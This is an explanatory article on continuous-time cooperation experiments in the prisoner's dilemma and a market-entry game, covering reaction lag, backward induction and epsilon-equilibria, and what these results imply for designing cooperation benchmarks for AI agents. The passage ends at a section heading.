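# What continuous-time cooperation experiments imply for testing AI agents

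## Background: repeated dilemmas, continuous time and AI agents

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone would be better off if nobody did. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 while researching game theory at the RAND Corporation, according to the entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners that gave the game its name. In most laboratory experiments since then, people choose either once or once per round. In a smaller group of experiments, people can change their choice at any moment and earn money by the second, and they cooperate far more. Researchers now test AI agents in the same dilemmas, mostly in rounds or steps.

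### The payoffs

Four payoffs define the game. Two cooperators earn R (the reward) each, and two defectors earn P (the punishment) each. If only one player defects, the defector earns T (the temptation payoff) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then earns a player more whatever the partner does: T instead of R if the partner cooperates, and P instead of S if the partner defects. Two players who both reason this way end up with P each when they could have had R. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

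Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, distinguish two motives for defecting, greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma contains both, Chicken only greed, and the Stag Hunt only fear. Leibo et al. also require 2R > T + S, so that a pair cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

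Experimenters pick all sorts of values for these payoffs, which makes results hard to compare. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, fix two of the four, setting mutual cooperation at 10 and the exploited cooperator's payoff at 0. The other two then become

x = 10(T − S)/(R − S) for temptation, and y = 10(P − S)/(R − S) for mutual defection.

| A player's own payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
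|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| Player defects | x | y |

The temptation payoff x must lie between 10 and 20. Below 10, players would have no reason to exploit a cooperator, and above 20, turn-taking, which pays x/2 on average, would beat mutual cooperation. The mutual-defection payoff y must lie between 0 and 10, because mutual defection has to pay more than the sucker payoff and less than mutual cooperation. Raising x makes defection more profitable, while raising y reduces the loss when cooperation collapses.

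*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of cooperation tests for language models, includes a prisoner's dilemma that pays T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Since R − S is 2, x = 10 × 3/2 = 15 and y = 10 × 1/2 = 5. By Friedman and Oprea's account, this is, after rescaling, the same game that Rapoport, Guyer and Gordon had people play for 300 rounds in 1976, with the average player cooperating about 55 percent of the time. When the language models played it once, almost all of them defected; only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. Because the people played 300 rounds and the models played one, this comparison doesn't show a difference between people and machines.

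Rescaling the payoffs might affect a language model, whose instructions contain the actual figures, even though it makes no difference to a player who simply maximises expected earnings. A careful comparison therefore also needs the original payoffs.

The public-goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. Each player either keeps a sum or puts it into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. With n players and a multiplier m, each unit contributed returns m/n to every member of the group. As long as m is more than 1 and less than n, a player loses money by contributing, but the group as a whole gains. In Tewolde and colleagues' three-player version, a contributor gives up 1 point and every player receives half a point. Each player ends up with 1.5 points if all three contribute and 1 point if nobody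 does. If only one player free-rides, that player gets 2 points and the two contributors get 1 each. Retaliation is harder to target than in a two-player game, because a player who stops contributing in order to punish the free-rider also punishes the other contributor.

### Repetition

Repeating the game lets a player respond to a partner's defection, which is impossible when the game is played only once. Two simple strategies for doing so recur throughout the literature. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for good. At x = 15 and y = 5, a partner who defects against this strategy gains 5 points in one round and gives up 5 in every remaining round. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last choice, so the punishment lasts only as long as the partner keeps defecting. Tit-for-tat won both computer tournaments that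 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat both cope badly with mistakes. Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation for the rest of the match (one complete game between the same players). Two tit-for-tat players can instead end up taking turns defecting, each punishing the other's last punishment. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, show this happening between two language-model agents that could not exchange messages. In a 30-round match, the program reversed each choice with a probability of 10 percent. One agent defected in round 6 to test the other. After that, one agent would retaliate just as the other returned to cooperation, and from about round 20 both defected until the end. This is a single match chosen as an illustration, but it follows the textbook pattern.

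Cooperation faces a different problem when both players know which round is last. In round 10 of a ten-round match, there are no later rounds to influence, so both players defect as they would in a single game. In round 9, they know they will both defect in round 10 whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate and defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and every earlier round. This argument is called backward induction. Under standard assumptions, it shows that defecting in every round is the only plan that neither player would want to abandon at any point.

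Those assumptions are strong. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, and certain that the other is certain. Each must also keep believing this even after nine rounds of cooperation that a rational partner would never have offered. People seldom play as these assumptions imply. In the ten-round experiments that Friedman and Oprea review, most experienced players cooperated early, but cooperation began to break down around the fifth round and was rare after the eighth.

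Experimenters can also remove the known last round by ending the match at random. Tewolde and colleagues continue each match with a probability of 0.8 after every round, so an average of four more rounds remain, however many have been played. With their payoffs, a player who defects against grim trigger gains 5 points on the 10-point scale immediately but loses about 20 in later rounds.

### One shot, rounds and continuous time

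Friedman and Oprea had students play the same dilemma in three formats, each lasting 60 seconds. In the one-shot format, players could change their choices throughout the minute but could not see their partner's, and only the final choices counted. The second format divided the minute into n equal rounds. The last choices in each round determined that round's payoffs, and players saw each other's choice only after the round ended. In the continuous-time format, players could see each other's current choice on the screen and switch at any time, and the computer responded in less than 50 milliseconds.

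In continuous play, earnings accrue as a flow payoff, at a rate that depends on both players' current choices, and each player's total for the match is the average rate over the minute. Suppose x is 15 and y is 5, and a pair cooperates for 50 seconds. One player then defects, the other follows a second later, and both defect for the remaining nine seconds. The first defector earns (50 × 10 + 1 × 15 + 9 × 5)/60 = 9.33 points, and her partner earns (50 × 10 + 1 × 0 + 9 × 5)/60 = 9.08. A full minute of cooperation would have paid each of them 10. If the minute had been divided into eight rounds, the defector would have collected the temptation payoff for a whole round of 7.5 seconds instead of for one second.

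The reaction lag, τ, is the time between one player's switch and the other's response, as a fraction of the match. It is about 0.017 in the continuous example and 0.125 with eight rounds. The three formats lie on one scale, the number of rounds in a match. A one-shot game has one round, and Friedman and Oprea estimate that more than 300 rounds come close to continuous time. They kept payoffs and match length constant, so the formats differed only in how often players could adjust their choices. In most of their continuous games, the median rate of mutual cooperation, the share of the match during which both players cooperate, was about 90 percent.

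Backward induction is also hard to apply in continuous time. The argument starts from the last round and moves to the one before it, but in continuous time no moment comes immediately before the last, because there are always others in between. If a theorist assumes a minimum reaction time τ and treats a match of length 1 as 1/τ rounds, backward induction applies again and predicts defection throughout. Other models of the same situation predict full cooperation or allow almost any outcome, so experiments were needed to find out what people do.

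### AI agents and extended dilemmas

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to an environment that its output can affect. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes an agent as a loop of observing, reasoning and acting. *The Shadow Self* (2026) describes the model as the agent's decision-making core, supported by a memory for context and external tools such as search engines.

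In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), five agents act in a small grid world. At every step, each agent receives fixed instructions and a message containing its view of the world, its available actions, a record of recent events and its own notes. The model replies with one action and, optionally, one change to the notes. If the reply is invalid, the agent stays where it is for that step.

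A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In Leibo and colleagues' work, each agent had a small neural network that estimated the future reward from every available action, given what the agent could see. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, then corrected its estimates based on what happened next. They report the agents' behaviour after 40 million steps of this learning. Such an agent's behaviour comes from the rewards and partners it had in training. A language model's training text, by contrast, may have included descriptions of the game. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best on the prisoner's dilemma either because it is simple or because it is so common in the models' training text.

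In the games described so far, cooperation is a single, labelled choice. Leibo and colleagues objected that real dilemmas extend over time, and that cooperation is a property of a policy, or whole way of acting, more than of any single act. They therefore introduced the extended social dilemma, which the technical literature calls a sequential social dilemma. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a while, and either agent can temporarily remove the other from play by hitting it twice with a beam. No single action is labelled "defect", but an agent that keeps firing at its rival to have the apples to itself is defecting.

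To check whether Gathering was a dilemma, they took peaceful policies learned where apples were plentiful and aggressive ones learned where apples were scarce, and matched them against each other for whole episodes. They used the total rewards as values for T, R, P and S and checked whether the usual inequalities held. Gathering and Wolfpack, a hunting game from the same paper, both qualified as prisoner's dilemmas, yet the same change in conditions could encourage cooperation in one and discourage it in the other. Agents can evidently behave differently in two games with the same kind of payoff table when play extends over time.

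Extended dilemmas for larger groups are now common. The test suite *SocialJax* (2025) covers public goods and shared resources, and Guo and colleagues build on one game of each kind. In Clean Up, the public goods game, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning the river. In Commons Harvest, the shared resource game, apples grow back more slowly when the group leaves fewer unpicked.

### The clock as a design choice

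In all these tests, the rule for when agents may act limits how quickly one can respond to another. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' 30-round match, the shortest possible reaction lag is 1/30 of the match, or 0.033. Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games last five rounds on average, so a response takes about a fifth of a typical match. Leibo and colleagues' episodes run for 1,000 steps, so the minimum lag is 0.001, though an agent in Gathering would need longer than that to turn round and hit its rival twice. The longest of these lags is 200 times the shortest, compared with 30 times in Friedman and Oprea's round-based matches, which ranged from 2 to 60 rounds.

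The dilemma itself doesn't require such a clock. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a shooting game for AI agents in which the world keeps moving while they think, and notes that most comparable multi-agent benchmarks pause until the model has answered. Habit may play a part, since developers trained language-model agents on turn-based interaction, as *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) notes. There are alternatives even for the plain prisoner's dilemma. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) let two language-model agents play for 60 simulated seconds and choose again every second, with payoffs that convert to x ≈ 16.7 and y ≈ 3.3.

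Only some findings from the human experiments should shape tests of AI agents. Some are almost arithmetic. A defector whose partner responds within a second collects the temptation payoff for at most a second, and this limits the gain for any agent, human or AI, that responds to its payoffs. Other findings depend on human psychology. Friedman and Oprea attributed some of the brief, unprofitable defections they saw to boredom, which gives little reason to expect the same of software.

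## How fast reactions sustain cooperation between two people

If a partner retaliates within a second, a player gains little by defecting, but people still have to notice this and act on it. Friedman and Oprea tested whether undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, would do so. None of them had played a prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory before. A typical session had ten participants and 32 one-minute matches. The computer paired people anonymously and at random for each match, so nobody could carry trust or a grudge from one match to the next. It also set both players' starting choices at random, so only about one match in four began with both players cooperating. In the others, at least one player had to switch before both were cooperating.

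In the instructions, which they reprinted in their 2009 working paper, Friedman and Oprea called the two choices A and B and the partner a "counterpart", and never mentioned cooperation. Participants earned 5 cents per point, so a full minute of mutual cooperation paid each player 50 cents. The four payoff sets combined a temptation payoff x of 14 or 18 with a mutual-defection payoff y of 4 or 8. Friedman and Oprea named the sets Easy, Mix-a, Mix-b and Hard because they expected less cooperation when either payoff was higher. Four sessions ran in continuous time, four divided the minute into eight rounds, and three used the one-shot format.

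Behaviour settled after about 12 matches. From then on, the median rates of mutual cooperation were:

| Payoff set | x | y | Continuous | Eight rounds | One shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 4 | 0.931 | 0.750 | 0 |
| Mix-a | 18 | 4 | 0.890 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Mix-b | 14 | 8 | 0.905 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 18 | 8 | 0.811 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs affected cooperation a great deal with eight rounds and very little in continuous time. With eight rounds, raising y from 4 to 8 lowered the median to zero at both levels of temptation. In continuous time, raising x or y alone had no statistically significant effect, and raising both lowered the median by 12 percentage points.

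These figures are medians. The averages in the working paper are less extreme, at about 71 percent in continuous time, 31 percent with eight rounds and under 5 percent in the one-shot game, but the three conditions rank in the same order. In continuous time, about two-thirds of pairs cooperated for more than 80 percent of the match, while a minority cooperated much less. With eight rounds, the most common result was no mutual cooperation at all, but about a third of pairs reached 75 percent or more. Any comparison of AI agents with the human figure of 90 percent should use medians for the agents too.

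### Inside a continuous match

Of the pairs that didn't start in mutual cooperation, 95 percent eventually reached it, and the median time was 2.89 seconds. Usually one player switched to cooperation and the other followed about a second later. By the fifth second, more than half of all pairs were cooperating, and this stayed true until the last few seconds, when cooperation collapsed. About 15 percent of pairs weren't cooperating until 14 seconds had passed, and a similar share had stopped by the time 16 seconds were left.

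Friedman and Oprea describe the typical behaviour as a cutoff strategy. The player cooperates as long as the partner does, answers defection with defection, and defects unprompted only after a chosen time, usually very late. The median response to a defection took 0.621 seconds, or about 1 percent of the match. Almost half of the observations contained no break from mutual cooperation, and another 30 percent contained just one. Where players did break it, the last moment of mutual cooperation typically came two to three seconds before the end.

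Some players also defected in the middle of a match, apparently to find out whether their partner was paying attention. In one match that Friedman and Oprea reproduce, a player defected after about 35 seconds, and her partner defected less than a second later. She soon went back to cooperating, he followed, and both cooperated until she defected again two or three seconds before the end. She finished with 9.50 points and he with 9.60, although she had exploited him twice. Whoever cooperates first is briefly exposed to the other's defection, and she had also been the first to cooperate at the start of the match.

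Friedman and Oprea call it repentance when the defector returns to cooperation first, and forgiveness when the injured player does. Among defections before the last ten seconds, the defector repented in 82 percent of cases and the partner forgave in another 16 percent. Both players kept defecting in only 1.7 percent, and 85 percent of the pairs eventually returned to mutual cooperation, so people were clearly not playing grim trigger.

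A few players tried what they called blitzing, which meant defecting and then cooperating again before their partner could react. One player earned a fraction of a penny this way, then kept doing it for several seconds until her partner defected in return. Blitzing is profitable only when one player can act faster than the other can respond. It mattered little between two students, but it could matter more in a test that pairs a fast program with a slow one.

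### The cost of defecting too early or too late

In continuous time, a player still gains by defecting just before the partner does, so both players have some reason to try to defect first. Friedman and Oprea explain why they mostly don't by comparing how much a player loses by defecting too early with how much they lose by waiting too long.

Let the match have length 1, and suppose that both players have the same reaction lag τ. The partner uses a cutoff strategy and plans to defect at time u. The best reply is to defect at u − τ. The partner then responds at exactly the moment when she was going to defect anyway, so the player collects the temptation payoff for as long as possible without shortening the period of cooperation any further than necessary. The player earns

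10(u − τ) + xτ + y(1 − u).

Now suppose that the player defects earlier, at u − z, where z is larger than τ. The temptation payoff still lasts only for τ, because the partner still responds after τ. Mutual defection, however, begins z − τ sooner than it would have, and during that extra time the player earns y instead of 10. Compared with the best reply, defecting too early costs

(10 − y)(z − τ).

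The opposite mistake is never to defect first. The player then cooperates until the partner defects at u, earns nothing for the time τ that it takes to respond, and earns y from then on. The total is

10u + 0 × τ + y(1 − u − τ).

Subtracting this from the best reply's earnings gives a cost of

(x + y − 10)τ.

The player missed a gain of x − 10 for a time τ just before u and earned 0 instead of y for a time τ just after it.

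A player who defects too early loses more the longer her partner would have kept cooperating. If she waits for her partner to defect first, her loss doesn't depend on when that happens, and it is smaller when her reaction lag is shorter. It can be smaller still if the match ends before she can respond. A player who has no idea when her partner will defect can therefore limit her losses by never defecting first, and with a short lag that limit is very low.

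With x = 18 and y = 4, a player who waits for the partner to defect first earns at most 12τ points less than the best reply would. In continuous time, with τ at 0.01, the difference is 0.12 points, or six-tenths of a cent. For example, if the partner plans to defect after 57 seconds, the best reply earns 9.78 points and waiting earns 9.66. Defecting after 30 seconds earns only 7.14, which falls short of the best reply by 22 times as much as waiting does.

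With eight rounds, τ is 1/8 and waiting can lose a player 1.5 points. If the partner plans to defect from the seventh round, the best reply is to defect from the sixth, which earns 9.5 points, while waiting earns 8.0. Defecting from the fifth round, one round too early, earns 8.75, so it is now better than waiting. In general, defecting early loses less than waiting as long as z is less than xτ/(10 − y), which is three times the lag with these payoffs. That is 1.8 seconds in continuous time and 22.5 seconds with eight rounds. Hardly anyone could reliably predict a partner's defection to within 1.8 seconds, but guessing which third of the match it will fall in is much easier.

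The same arithmetic explains why a higher y reduced cooperation so much with eight rounds. Suppose the payoffs are Hard, x = 18 and y = 8, and the partner starts by cooperating. A player who defects in every round gets 18 once and 8 seven times, an average of 9.25. A player who never defects first averages 10 if the partner also cooperates to the end, but only 8.75 if the partner defects in the last round alone. A player who expects that last-round defection therefore does better by defecting from the start. With the Mix-b payoffs, the two plans tie at 8.75. With Mix-a, defecting throughout averages 5.75, far less than the 8.75 from cooperating with a partner who defects in the last round.

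A player also loses little by starting to cooperate when the lag is short. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation earns y less until the partner follows, for a total loss of yτ. With the Hard payoffs and eight rounds, that loss is a full point. Mutual cooperation earns only 2 points more than mutual defection over a whole match, so the pair would have to cooperate for half of the match to make up the loss. In continuous time, about 2.4 seconds of cooperation would be enough. Players' earnings in Friedman and Oprea's working paper fit this pattern. About 40 percent of switches from mutual defection to cooperation brought a gain, often a large one, because the partner followed. Most of the others led to almost no loss, because the player quickly switched back. Breaking off mutual cooperation brought no significant gain on average, and with the Easy payoffs it brought a loss.

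### From the two costs to a predicted rate

Friedman and Oprea took the comparison of the two mistakes from the economist Roy Radner, who worked it out in 1986 for dilemmas with a long but fixed number of rounds. Radner saw that in a long game, waiting until almost the end is close to the best reply whatever the partner's cutoff. With T rounds, the shortfall from the best reply is at most about (x + y − 10)/T. Waiting is therefore nearly a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other against every partner. Radner's argument doesn't refute backward induction, because the best reply to any cutoff is still to defect a little sooner.

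Players who don't mind losing such a small amount have no reason to start the race to defect first. Game theorists call the result an epsilon-equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player could gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing. (Theorists who set the lag to exactly zero can do without this tolerance.)

To derive a number from this, Friedman and Oprea had to make further assumptions. In their model, both players cooperate at the start, have the same lag and never cooperate again after a defection. Players may choose different cutoffs, but nobody uses one that earns less on average than never defecting first. The cutoffs are spread evenly between the earliest one in use and the end of the match.

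The prediction follows in three steps.

1. A player doesn't know her partner's cutoff, only the average one. Defecting first does as well as waiting if it comes no more than about xτ/(10 − y) before that average, which is the break-even point found above. This fixes the earliest cutoff that anybody would use.
2. Because the cutoffs are evenly spread, the average lies halfway between the earliest cutoff and the end. The earliest cutoff must then be 2xτ/(10 − y) before the end. For Mix-a, that means the last 3.6 seconds in continuous time, but the last 45 seconds with eight rounds.
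3. Mutual cooperation ends as soon as either player defects. For half of all pairs to be still cooperating at some moment, each player must have a chance of √½, or about 71 percent, of not having reached her cutoff yet. The moment when this is true comes 71 percent of the way back from the end to the earliest cutoff.

Multiplying 2xτ/(10 − y) by √½ gives the predicted median rate of mutual cooperation:

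1 − √2·x·τ/(10 − y).

When the expression is negative, the formula predicts no cooperation. The formula has no free parameters, because Friedman and Oprea set x and y and either measured or imposed τ. For continuous time, it predicts cooperation rates of 0.97, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.87 for the four payoff sets, from Easy to Hard, and the observed medians were 0.93, 0.89, 0.91 and 0.81. For eight rounds, it predicts 0.59, 0.47, 0 and 0, and the observed medians were 0.75, 0.50, 0 and 0.

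The predictions are most clearly wrong for the Easy set with eight rounds, where people cooperated for about one round more than predicted. In continuous time, most of the predictions are slightly too high, partly because the formula assumes that every pair cooperates from the start. Real pairs often took about three seconds, or 5 percent of the match, to begin cooperating.

### The follow-up sessions

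Friedman and Oprea built this model after seeing the first results, so a good fit to those results was a weak test. They therefore ran three more sessions, all with the Mix-a payoffs, in which they changed only the number of rounds per match. Each participant played six matches at each length of 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 and 60 rounds, in rising, falling and random order. Every match still lasted a minute.

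For each number of rounds, the table gives the lag, the most a player can lose by waiting, and the predicted median. The last column comes from the line 0.573 − 1.001τ, which Friedman and Oprea fitted to the average rates in their working paper.

| Rounds | Lag τ | Most that waiting can cost (points) | Predicted median | Average, from fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.017 | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
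| 30 | 0.033 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 0.067 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The observed medians followed the predicted ones closely. With two or four rounds, the median pair never established cooperation. The median rose from eight rounds on, and with 60 rounds it came close to the continuous-time level. Friedman and Oprea also recorded when pairs last cooperated, and the prediction generally fell between that time and the overall cooperation rate. This fit is impressive for a formula with no adjustable parameters, especially since the same people changed their behaviour between matches when only the number of rounds changed.

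Average cooperation also falls as the lag grows, but the fitted line is only about a quarter as steep as the formula's, which has a slope of −4.24 for these payoffs. A straight line is a crude summary and probably understates cooperation at 60 rounds. Even so, some pairs evidently cooperated where the formula predicts no cooperation, and others failed to cooperate where it predicts nearly full cooperation. The formula describes the median pair, so it isn't a reliable forecast for any particular match.

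In the working paper, pairs who played more, shorter rounds cooperated more at the start of a match and kept cooperating for longer. When the rounds were short enough, cooperation also increased during the first part of the match, which didn't happen with eight rounds.

### Weak points in the explanation

Friedman and Oprea acknowledge gaps in their theory, including its restriction to simple cutoff strategies. Their model leaves out forgiveness, although real pairs repaired most of their breakdowns. They conjecture, without proving it, that richer strategies wouldn't affect the analysis when the lag is negligible, but a lag of 1/8 isn't negligible.

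A more serious problem is that many other epsilon-equilibria exist. If everybody defects from the first moment, nobody can gain by changing, however short the lag. The theory therefore shows that high cooperation can last, but not that it must arise. Friedman and Oprea focus on the equilibria that matched what they had observed, and say their justification is ultimately empirical.

The two losses help explain why people cooperated. With the Mix-a payoffs, defecting at once is better than waiting only if the average partner would have defected within the first three lags. Three lags last 1.8 seconds in continuous time and 22.5 seconds with eight rounds, and a moderately pessimistic player might well expect defection within 22.5 seconds. A short lag therefore makes cooperation worth trying even for a player who has little confidence in the partner, but two players who are both certain that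 the other will defect immediately will still defect at any lag. Whether an AI agent cooperates in fast play will therefore depend partly on what it expects of its partner, which a tester can vary by changing the partner's known record or instructions.

The loss that players must be willing to overlook also grows with the lag. In the model, this loss is at most 0.6 cents a match in continuous time, which people could plausibly ignore. With eight rounds it can reach 7.5 cents, or 15 percent of what full cooperation pays. The expected loss is smaller than this maximum because players don't know their partner's cutoff in advance, but it's less obvious that people would ignore it. An agent trained to maximize its score might not overlook even the continuous-time loss.

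The assumption of evenly spread cutoffs doesn't fit the data very well either, because real cutoffs were bunched towards the end of the match. This bunching makes the earliest worthwhile cutoff later, so the formula's estimate of cooperation is too low. If enough players quit early instead, the earliest worthwhile cutoff would move earlier and cooperation could unravel completely.

The number of rounds changes several things at once. In an eight-round match, a player can't see the partner's new choice until the round ends, can't act on it before the next round, and has to choose without knowing the partner's current choice. The formula combines these effects in τ. Friedman and Oprea's design can't separate them, and the two suggest further experiments with alternating moves, noticeable delays before a switch takes effect, and choices that stay locked for a while.

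### What a single tick length can measure

Most tests of AI agents fix the tick, the shortest interval at which choices can change, and report a cooperation rate. In humans, that rate can depend heavily on the tick. With the Hard payoffs, the median pair of students cooperated for 81 percent of a continuous match but for none of an eight-round match. A language model that never cooperated in the eight-round version would have matched the typical student, and the tester couldn't tell from that result whether the model would cooperate in faster play.

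A comparison between two payoff sets can mislead in the same way. Moving from Easy to Hard lowers the median given by the formula from 0.78 to 0.15 with 15 rounds, but only from about 0.95 to 0.79 with 60. A tester who used 15 rounds might conclude that players are very sensitive to payoffs, while one who used 60 might conclude that the same players barely respond to them.

A better test would run the same match at several tick lengths and report the whole curve of results. The tick lengths should cover both ends of the curve, which for the Mix-a payoffs means dividing the match into roughly four rounds at one end and 60 or more at the other. The length of the match and the total payoffs should stay the same, as they did in the human sessions. If a tester adds rounds at the same pay per round, the ticks get shorter and the total stakes grow, and the tester can't tell which of the two changed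 the agents' behaviour.

The tester also needs to measure how fast the agents respond, because the tick sets only the minimum lag. In the continuous sessions, the software responded almost at once, so the lag depended on the students' own speed. A simple way to measure an agent's lag is to pair it with a scripted partner, a program with a fixed strategy, that defects at a set moment, and count the ticks until the agent responds.

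Based on the human results, Nishimoto and colleagues, who brought the continuous dilemma to language-model agents, warn that delays between agents may seriously hinder cooperation. This is reasonable to expect of agents that weigh what they stand to gain and lose, because those gains and losses depend only on the payoffs and the lag. But it may not hold for an agent that cooperates or defects out of habit. Such an agent would cooperate at the same rate with 4 rounds as with 60, and a researcher who tested only one tick length could easily mistake it for one that responds to incentives.

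## What happens when the reaction lag is removed or restored

The students in Friedman and Oprea's experiment took about 0.6 seconds to respond to a defection, so even their continuous matches had a reaction lag. Standard equilibrium analysis predicts defection with any lag, however short, but allows full cooperation with none. In *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, Calford and Oprea (2017) removed the lag in the laboratory and then restored it in different amounts.

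### Why a tiny lag matters so much in theory

With any positive lag τ, each player's best reply is to defect τ before the partner does. Repeating this reasoning leads both players to defect from the start. A shorter lag only adds steps to the argument, about a hundred when τ is 0.01 and a thousand when it is 0.001.

With no reaction lag, backward induction can't take its first step, which requires a point where retaliation is no longer possible. If a player defects early, her partner defects at the same instant, so she collects the temptation payoff for no time at all. Waiting until near the end doesn't help her, because there is no last moment before the end, and her partner can still retaliate at any moment before it. The end itself is a single instant, during which nobody earns anything.

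This makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. Mutual defection from the start is still an equilibrium, and so is cooperating until any later moment and then defecting. Bergin and MacLeod (1993) found in *Continuous Time Repeated Games* that equilibria can often produce every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what she can guarantee herself, which in this game is the mutual-defection payoff.

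Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, reached a much more specific prediction for games of this kind, full cooperation, by discarding weakly dominated strategies, meaning those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Suppose both players react instantly, and one is choosing between a plan to defect after 20 seconds and a plan to cooperate for the full minute. If the partner defects after 10 seconds, the two plans earn the same. If the partner would have waited 40 seconds, the first plan loses 20 seconds of cooperation. Planning to cooperate for longer never reduces a player's earnings and sometimes raises them, so only full cooperation survives.

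Removing the lag also leaves "defect immediately afterwards" without a precise meaning. *Multi-Stage Game Theory in Continuous Time* (Rosu, 2006) points out that there is no first moment after a given time t. *Agreements of Continuous-Time Games* (Panov, 2022) repeats an example from Bergin and MacLeod in which both players cooperate at the start, and afterwards cooperate if nobody has defected before and defect otherwise. Suppose both cooperate up to and including second 30 and defect at every moment after it. The defection at second 31 follows one at 30.5, which follows one at 30.25, and so on without end. There is no first defection, so neither player ever breaks the rule. The same two strategies are therefore consistent with full cooperation and also with a collapse at any time.

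Theorists avoid this by restricting what players may do. Simon and Stinchcombe treat continuous time as the limit of ever finer grids of rounds and cap the number of times a player can switch. Bergin and MacLeod require every choice to last for some positive time and then let that time shrink towards zero.

### A match that stops for replies

Calford and Oprea used a market-entry game instead of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide when to enter a market, and entry is final. Both do better by waiting together, up to a point, but each would like to enter slightly before the other. Calford and Oprea chose this game partly because the best joint outcome comes 40 percent of the way through the match, so a player who cooperates until the end out of habit or goodwill would miss it.

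Calford (2016) gives the payoff formula in a doctoral thesis that contains a full version of the study. With t as a fraction of the match, two players who enter together at t each earn

120(1 − t) − 100(1 − t)² points.

That is 20 points at the start and 36 points, the maximum, at t = 0.4. If one player instead enters at t and the other follows after a delay d, then, compared with entering together at t, the leader gains

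[280 + 200(1 − t)]d − 200d² points,

and the follower loses

[120 − 92(1 − t)]d − 8d² points.

In a 60-second match, a player who enters at 12 seconds, half a second before the other player, earns 35.7 points instead of 32. The follower earns 31.6. The gain from entering first is much larger than the loss from entering second, so the temptation to pre-empt is strong.

The software removed the lag by stopping the match clock for five seconds whenever somebody entered. Players learned from the instructions (reprinted in Calford and Oprea 2017, *Supplement to "Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty"*) that a reply during the freeze would count as simultaneous and that both would then earn the same amount. If the partner didn't reply, the clock started again and the partner's earnings began to fall. Five seconds was about ten times the usual human lag in this game, so anybody who wanted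 to reply in time could.

The freeze eliminates the gain from pre-emption. Suppose one player plans to enter at 24 seconds. With a half-second lag, her partner can enter at 23.5 and earn 39.3 points. With the freeze, she replies before the clock moves, so both get 35.99, slightly less than the 36 they would have earned by waiting.

The main conditions used the same payoffs. In one, 60-second matches ran in four-second steps, and players couldn't see an entry until the step ended. Another had 60-second matches with the freeze. The other three ran in continuous time without the freeze, with matches of 10, 60 and 280 seconds. Players reacted in about half a second whatever the match length, so the lag was a smaller share of a longer match. Including two further conditions described below, 274 students at the University of British Columbia took part, each playing 30 matches with randomly changing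 partners.

### Entry times with and without the lag

The table gives the median entry times as fractions of the match. Calford and Oprea adjusted them statistically, because once one player has entered, nobody can observe how long the other meant to wait.

| Condition | Lag, as a share of the match | Subgame-perfect prediction | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-second steps | 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
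| Continuous, 10 seconds | 0.05 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Continuous, 60 seconds | 0.008 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Continuous, 280 seconds | 0.002 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 60 seconds with freeze | 0 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.392 |

The predictions come from subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be a best reply from every point in the match onwards. At the two extremes, people behaved much as the theory allows. Almost everybody entered at once in the stepped matches, and almost everybody waited until about 24 seconds in the matches with the freeze. The second result supports Simon and Stinchcombe's way of choosing among equilibria, because entering at any earlier time would also have been an equilibrium.

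Between the extremes, people waited longer to enter as the lag shrank. With a lag of 0.2 percent of the match, they waited for about a third of the match. Exact equilibrium theory instead predicts immediate entry at every positive lag and a sudden jump in waiting time at zero. An epsilon-equilibrium allows waiting once the lag is short enough, but it allows every entry time from 0 to 0.4 equally, so it can't explain why waiting rose gradually.

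The slower matches also gave players more time to think, which might explain some of the difference between 10 and 280 seconds. Extra thinking time across the match can't explain why adding the freeze raised the median entry time from about 11 seconds to about 24 in the continuous 60-second matches, since match length and payoffs were the same with and without it. The freeze gave the second player time to consider a reply, but few seem to have needed it, since over 95 percent of second movers entered at their first opportunity in both the stepped matches and those with the freeze.

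### Uncertainty about the partner

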